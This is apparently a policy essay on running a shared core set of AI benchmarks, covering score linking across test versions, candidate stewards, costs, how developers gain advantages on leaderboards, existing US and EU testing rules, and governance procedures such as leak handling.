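The index now uses 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Old and new models rarely have scores on the same tests, but models released between them often share tests with both. Epoch fits all the results together.

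Epoch adjusts scores before combining them. On multiple-choice tests, it counts the score expected from random guessing as zero. It also corrects for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had faults in 43% of its problems, so a perfect model could score only 57%. Epoch would rescale a score of 40% on that version to about 70%. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch uses only the new result.

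Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no margin of error because Epoch chose them, though nobody knows the models' abilities exactly. Epoch puts the original GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130. That interval is wide, because a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

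Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's value on its index can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive. It also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models train towards benchmarks more than other developers do. If so, the index would understate how far behind those models are.

The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory. Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* says the scale stays consistent over time, so people can compare models released years apart. The company uses data from its own tests, which should reduce differences in procedure, whereas Epoch also uses scores from developers and other leaderboards. But Artificial Analysis describes its method in only one sentence and doesn't say which models serve as anchors or how uncertain the results are.

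Outside researchers have also linked the same company's scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) placed 733 model versions on one scale, using tests from 2024 to 2026. GPT-4o was a useful anchor because it had results on 17 of the measures, spread over the whole period. The scale fits most measures well but some much less well. The correlation between a measure's actual scores and those predicted by the scale was typically 0.88, but as low as 0.70 for one measure.

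Government testers use this approach too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it estimated was about eight months behind the best models. On the scale in CAISI (2026), a 200-point gain triples the odds of solving a task. The later model in the worked example would be about 67 points ahead of the earlier one.

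### How a steward could link the tests in a core set

Before changing a test, the steward could run about 30 models on both the old and new versions, including some from every part of the score range. With 200 questions in each version and an average of $2 per question per model, this would cost $24,000.

Open-weight models are especially useful for linking versions of a test. The steward can keep copies indefinitely and run them on its own computers, so the questions never reach a developer. The steward could even link two versions that have no questions in common, without sending retired questions to anyone. But open-weight models are well behind the best closed models, so a link based only on them would be least reliable for the leading models. An overlap period like SPEC's would solve this problem by adding closed models' results on both versions.

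The steward should do this before the old test is saturated, because small differences near the top of a test become large on the log-odds scale. The difference between 98% and 99% is 0.70 units, compared with 0.04 between 52% and 53%. A score of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so a warning test on which every model scores 0% can't be linked in this way.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more automatic method for question banks that change continuously. The method analyses each period's results separately, then stretches and shifts the new scale until the shared questions match their earlier difficulty as closely as possible. It gives more weight to questions with more answers and leaves out any whose estimates are too unstable. It repeats the matching for many plausible sets of estimates to show how uncertain the link between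 the scales is.

Each test in the core should have its own scale, because a new coding test can continue the series of scores from an old coding test but not a series on refusing harmful requests. The steward should publish the original percentages beside the linked scores, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty of the link. If the links calculated from different anchor models differ by more than chance would explain, the steward should start a new series and explain why.

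## Who should control the set, and what would make developers run it?

A steward has to write new questions, keep them secret and link old tests to new ones, which takes permanent staff, money and access to developers' models. The steward also needs developers to run the tests and accept results they dislike. Four kinds of organisation could do the job, and each would be weak at some part of it.

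### Four possible stewards

| Steward | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to secret material | Legitimacy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Depends on money and politics | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks | From companies, good; from politicians, poor | Best, including classified information | Weak in rival countries |
| Industry consortium | Moderate | Strong, since members build the models | Poor | Good for commercial secrets only | Good if members come from many countries |
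| Formal standards organisation | Slow | Depends on who volunteers | Moderate | Poor | Best |
| Independent non-profit | Can be fast | Good, within limits on pay | Good if developers don't fund it | Only what others agree to share | Varies |

These ratings are judgements, and a particular organisation could easily do better or worse than its type.

**A government institute** could control the set. The obvious American candidate is the NIST centre that worked with Scale AI on DualChem. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has excellent access to models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them in classified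 settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Its independence is much less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre got a new director in April who lost the job within days, and that the next one resigned after a few months. It has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Publishing results is most of a steward's job, so an institute that might have to stop publishing is a risky choice.

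In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but not necessarily harder to influence.

Government work can also be slow. The centre and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem, their first benchmark, 20 months later. The tests that Artificial Analysis dropped had typically lasted only ten months. Later benchmarks will probably take less time than the first, and Scale told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the process in other fields. The government chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the expertise, which is a sensible division of labour. But Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so a developer whose models would be tested part-owned the company that wrote the test.

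**An industry consortium** has the people who understand the models best. At SPEC and MLPerf, rival companies vote on the rules and check each other's results, which works well because one company's inflated score harms the others. Rivals can't be relied on in the same way for safety tests, because they might all prefer to avoid a test that made every company's models look dangerous.

**A formal standards organisation** such as ISO has members from the United States, China and most other countries, so its decisions would carry more weight abroad than those of any one government. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, so a list of tests approved that way could be out of date before anyone used it.

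ISO avoids this problem for information that changes often. Its standard for currency codes defines the system, and a separate maintenance agency updates the list of codes when a country changes its currency. A standard for core sets could likewise specify how a steward chooses and retires tests, and leave the list of tests to a faster body.

**An independent non-profit** can change a test as soon as its staff agree, and it can publish results that embarrass a government. But it can't compel anyone to give it a model, and it needs a source of funding. Its independence may also change. Chatbot Arena began as a university research project, and its operators later formed a company that raised $100 million in 2025.

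A combination would probably work better than any one of the four. A non-profit with public money could choose the benchmarks and run most of the programme, while government institutes handled the questions about weapons. If politicians interfered with an institute, the rest of the set would survive.

### What a steward would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a limited version of the NIST centre would need $26 million a year to do everything the US government's AI plan assigns to it, and a fully equipped version $84 million. The centre had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. The president requested $27 million for 2027. ABC News puts the centre's annual allocation, without the loan, at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

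| Part of the $84 million | Cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contracts, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

Two of IFP's assumptions don't suit a core set. The record of saturated tests suggests that tests need major updates sooner than the many years IFP expects, so a steward would need to keep most of its test builders instead of letting them move on to other work. IFP also assigns few staff to tests of general capability, because companies already do these well, but such tests would make up about half of a core set. However, the budget also includes work that a steward wouldn't do, such as studying how other countries use AI.

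The core set alone would cost a roughly estimated $20 million a year, before support staff and payments to question writers. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 30 would cost $10.5 million. Five runs of ten tests on an expensive model cost about $65,000. At that price, testing all 139 models that the 11 prominent developers released in 2025 would cost about $9 million. Many of those models would be much cheaper to run, and some only produce images or sound, so the testing cost should be lower in practice. Even so, the NIST centre couldn't take on the job with its present budget.

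### How developers can influence a test

Money and access can give a developer an advantage even if nobody breaks a rule. Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, which involved 243 models from 42 providers. They found several advantages for large developers:

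- **Private tests.** Some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model and make only one result public. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.
- **Data.** Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data from the contests and OpenAI 20.4%. Eighty-three open-weight models received 29.7% between them.
- **Removals.** The operators had quietly withdrawn 205 models, although they officially listed only 47 as withdrawn. Open models were more likely to disappear.

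Arena data can be valuable for training. When the researchers increased its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Private testing helps developers partly through luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will on average be about 16 points above the versions' true level.

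The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said they publish a score only for the version a developer releases publicly, and that one company submitting more models doesn't make the system unfair to another. They called the paper's simulation of private testing flawed, since the version with the best score may really be the best. They also pointed out that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the 112% gain isn't evidence about human votes.

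The reply is right that new votes after a model's release would gradually remove the 16 points gained by luck. But new votes wouldn't remove the advantage of trying 27 styles on voters and keeping the one they liked best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result. Still, the operators didn't dispute that private testing took place. A steward could avoid the argument by giving every developer the same small number of attempts.

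In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When the operators added the version people could download, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but a reader could easily have missed this. The operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected from developers, and they changed the policy. San Joaquin and colleagues use Meta's tuned version to show how commercial incentives distort benchmarks.

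The steward of a core set should check that the model it tested is the one the developer released. For an open-weight model, it can compare the tested files with the released ones. For a closed model, it can repeat part of the test through the public service after release.

Epoch AI published the FrontierMath test in November 2024, but didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch said its contract had prevented an earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

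There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Research-level problems are expensive, and the test might not have existed without OpenAI's money. But OpenAI's competitors couldn't see the problems, so the companies weren't competing on equal terms, and outsiders couldn't take this into account until the disclosure.

### Who should run the tests?

| | The developer | The steward | An accredited third party |
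|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Knows how to get the best from its model | Treats every model the same way | Adds staff without enlarging the steward |
| Main risk | Reports a flattering run | Runs out of money or loses access | Tries to please whoever chooses and pays it |
| Secret questions | The developer sees them | Fewest people see them | More organisations hold copies |
| Best use | Public tests of capability | Secret tests and random checks | Safeguards and dangerous abilities |

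FrontierMath also shows why a second tester is useful. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 on an older set of problems, and may have used more computing power. Its score could have been accurate and still have misled people who bought o3 because of it.

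Developers should still run some tests. They can run a public test every week while they train a model, and they know which prompts and tools suit it. Somebody else should also test for dangerous abilities, because developers have little reason to try hard to find them.

**The clearinghouse proposal.** Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out a system of third-party auditors for the United States. It points out that carmakers don't rate their own crash safety, whereas claims about AI safety rest on the company's own tests or on testers the company selects. It recommends that Congress:

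1. create a clearinghouse with direct government oversight of AI auditing firms
2. require auditors to meet minimum standards before they receive accreditation
3. pay for audits through a fee that AI companies choose to join
4. have the clearinghouse assign an auditor to each audit.

The fourth recommendation deals with the main weakness of third-party testing, which is that a strict auditor can lose customers to a lenient one when developers choose their own auditors. An auditor has much less reason to please the developer if the clearinghouse makes the choice. The federation prefers this arrangement to direct testing by a federal agency because it expects two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to make agencies less independent and less expert.

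The voluntary fee is a weakness because the developers who most need an audit could refuse to pay it. The clearinghouse would also have a government overseer, so it would still face some of the political pressure it is meant to avoid. Accreditation shows that auditors are competent but doesn't determine which tests they should run. A clearinghouse would therefore work well alongside a core set, with the steward naming the tests and the clearinghouse assigning auditors to run them.

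**Random checks** would cost much less than having outsiders run everything. If developers ran all ten core tests themselves and the steward repeated three on each of the 139 models, the repeats would cost at most about $2.7 million, compared with $9 million for all ten. If a developer misreported two of the ten results, the chance that three tests chosen at random would include at least one of them is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53%. If the developer did this at three releases, the chance would be about 90%. The steward should announce which tests it will repeat only after the developer has submitted its results.

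Random checks require access to the developer's model, so the steward still needs an agreement that provides it. The checks also won't catch a developer that trained on the questions, because its model would do just as well when the steward repeated the test.

### What obliges developers to run tests today?

Several laws, agreements and government programmes already deal with AI testing. None of them gives developers a public list of benchmarks to run.

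| Source | Status in December 2026 | Names specific benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Law, enforceable since 2 August | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, a way to show compliance with the Act | No |
| NIST centre's agreements | Voluntary, with five developers | None that NIST has announced |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, finished in August | Unknown, because it is unpublished |
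| US defence department's request | Closed to responses in March | No, it asks companies to propose methods |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | None in the sponsors' summary |

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act defines which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also take account of benchmarks, and Article 51(3) lets it add to them as technology changes. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents.

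The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers can use question sets, longer tasks, red-teaming and other methods. Under the code, they should use outside evaluators in many cases, but it does not specify which tests to run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

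The Commission can now enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A small team would find it easier to compare developers using results from the same ten tests than from dozens of different ones, so a core set could help the AI Office as much as it helps readers.

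The AI Office could start by publishing a list of tests that developers should no longer use to measure dangerous abilities, as San Joaquin and colleagues suggest. Under their proposal, developers selling models in the EU would then have to update their published results by a set date. Maintaining this list would require much the same staff and procedures as maintaining a core set.

**Agreements with the NIST centre.** The NIST centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements provide for tests before and after release. They show that companies will voluntarily hand over their best models, as a steward would need them to. But because the testing is private, outsiders can't tell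 which tests the centre ran or, now that it has stopped publishing its reports, how the models did.

**The White House framework** covers models' hacking abilities. It comes from a June executive order that created a classified benchmarking process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). When a model reaches a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before anyone else gets it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that publicly funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

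In August, the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A lawsuit against federal agencies followed in September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-October the framework was still secret. It was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The uncertainty about sharing would be a problem for an international steward, because American developers might not know whether they were free to take part.

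While even the list of tests stays secret, the framework can't serve as a core set.

The heads of large AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment in September to use outside auditors. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings, and the agreement mentions no penalties.

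**The defence department** has asked companies, in a request known as Mystic Depot, for a harness and for methods of creating benchmarks that the government would define. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the benchmarks should resist gaming, adapt as models change, use open models as a baseline and work with unclassified, secret and top-secret material. The harness should also measure whether people and AI working together do better than either alone. The request resembles a specification for a core set, but the tests would serve the department's own missions, and the public would probably never see many of them.

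**Two proposals in Congress** could go further by giving a steward legal backing, but neither is law. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell released a separate framework in October that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

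### Run it or explain why not

The lightest option is to ask developers to report a result or explain why they haven't, with no penalty. British companies have followed a similar "comply or explain" rule on how they are run since the 1990s.

Economists have a theory, called unravelling, of why this can work without a penalty. Suppose five developers would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test, and none has published. A buyer who knows only the range assumes that each would score 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Buyers now assume that the other three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The remaining two then average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and buyers can guess that its score is low.

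This works only if buyers notice a missing score and can rule out innocent reasons for it. A small company that can't afford the test looks just as bad as one hiding a score of 10, but if buyers accept any excuse, the company with the bad score can claim it had no time to run the test.

The main risk is therefore that AI developers could easily comply by giving uninformative reasons for missing results. Britain's Financial Reporting Council has criticised companies for explanations of this kind. The steward could accept only a few reasons, such as "the model doesn't read images", and give each one an expiry date. It should also publish its own table of missing results, so that readers don't have to search every developer's website. Cost shouldn't be an accepted reason for skipping tests of dangerous abilities, and the steward could offer to pay for them.

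### Purchasing rules

A government or large company can refuse to buy a model unless its developer has reported the core results. The US government already does something like this with encryption, requiring federal agencies to use products that an accredited laboratory has tested against a NIST standard, FIPS 140. Suppliers take part because they want the contracts, and other customers benefit from the same tests.

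Purchasing rules can take effect much sooner than a law, and a buyer can drop them if they don't work. But they don't affect a developer that gives its model away or has no interest in government contracts. Scores can also turn into a pass mark, since an official choosing between two bids will be tempted to pick the one with the higher score, whatever the steward says about the test's limits.

The burden is greatest for small developers, although their models will usually cost far less to run than the one behind the $65,000 estimate. The rules could have tiers, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

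A developer's size is an imperfect guide to danger, however. A small company can release a very capable open-weight model, and once people have downloaded it, nobody can take it back. A better arrangement would exempt small developers from most capability tests but have the steward pay for their tests of dangerous abilities.

### A legal mandate

A law could require every developer above some threshold to run the core set, with fines for refusing. This is the only one of the three approaches that can influence a developer with no interest in reputation or contracts, but it also creates the most serious risks.

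A law that requires specific tests could freeze the list. If legislators had named the popular tests of 2023, developers would now be legally required to run MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, which are all saturated. Legislators should name the steward and the procedure for choosing tests, and let the steward change the list. The EU's power to update benchmarks under Article 51(3) is a partial solution, but the European Parliament and member states have at least three months to object to each change. That delay would be far too long if a test had leaked, though tolerable for replacing a saturated one.

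Another risk is capture, in which the companies subject to the rules gain control of them. Large developers could argue for tests that suit their models, or for procedures too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Even if no one did anything improper, a steward that made companies earn their votes with work, as SPEC does, would favor large developers. OpenAI could spare a whole team and would probably have far more influence than a company with ten employees.

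A legal duty also makes mistakes more serious. If a steward wrongly declares a test valid, developers waste some money when the test is voluntary, but when it is compulsory, a developer may be fined over a faulty task and will use lawyers to challenge the fine. Starting with "run it or explain why not" would give the steward time to find out which tests work before anyone has to run them. Legislators could then make only the best-established tests compulsory, probably beginning with those for dangerous abilities, where a developer's failure to report results could do the most harm.

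### A minimal set of rules for the steward

Whatever its legal form, a steward needs a few rules that it can't change to suit a particular case. The numbers below are suggestions.

A board of nine could serve three-year terms, with three members' terms ending each year and a limit of two terms per member. A new government or a large donor could then replace only a third of the board in its first year. Nobody should be able to dismiss a member except for misconduct, a rule that would have protected the NIST centre's director in April.

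**Conflicts of interest.** Developers' employees shouldn't vote, because almost any change to the list helps some developers and hurts others. They could share their expertise with the board through an advisory group. Board members should declare shares, grants and consulting work in a public register, and wait a year before taking a job with a developer. For each test, the steward should state who paid for it, who owns it and which developers have seen any of the questions. FrontierMath shows why the steward should publish this statement before any scores.

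**Notice of changes.** The steward should announce a new test's subject and rules at least three months before its results count, and invite comments. It should settle the list of tests before seeing how the next models score. Otherwise, people could reasonably suspect it of adding a test because one company had done well on it.

**Appeals.** The earlier proposals for appeals against retiring a test could also cover admitting one, but developers need a separate way to challenge a score. The steward could send a developer its result and the logs 10 working days before publication. If the developer found an error that the steward wouldn't correct, an independent reviewer with access to the secret questions would decide within 20 working days. The score should still appear on time, with a note that it is under appeal, so that a developer can't use an appeal to delay a bad score until after a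 launch.

**Leaks.** When secret questions get out, a normal vote would take too long, so the steward needs a procedure that a few people can start:

1. Anyone can report a suspected leak to a named contact, who replies within a day.
2. Any two board members can suspend the test immediately. The full board must confirm or reverse the decision within a week.
3. The steward announces the suspension without repeating or describing the leaked questions. If the test concerns weapons, it tells the responsible government institute first.
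4. It works out when the leak began and adds a warning to every score from after that date. It doesn't delete them, because most developers will have done nothing wrong.
5. It brings in reserve questions and links them to the original test, using older models whose training ended before the leak.
6. Within 60 days, it publishes an account of what happened and says whether the test will return.

The steward should rehearse this once a year with an invented leak, and should always keep enough reserve questions for one complete replacement. Without any reserve, the fifth step could take months, and developers would have no result to report on what might be the most important test in the set.
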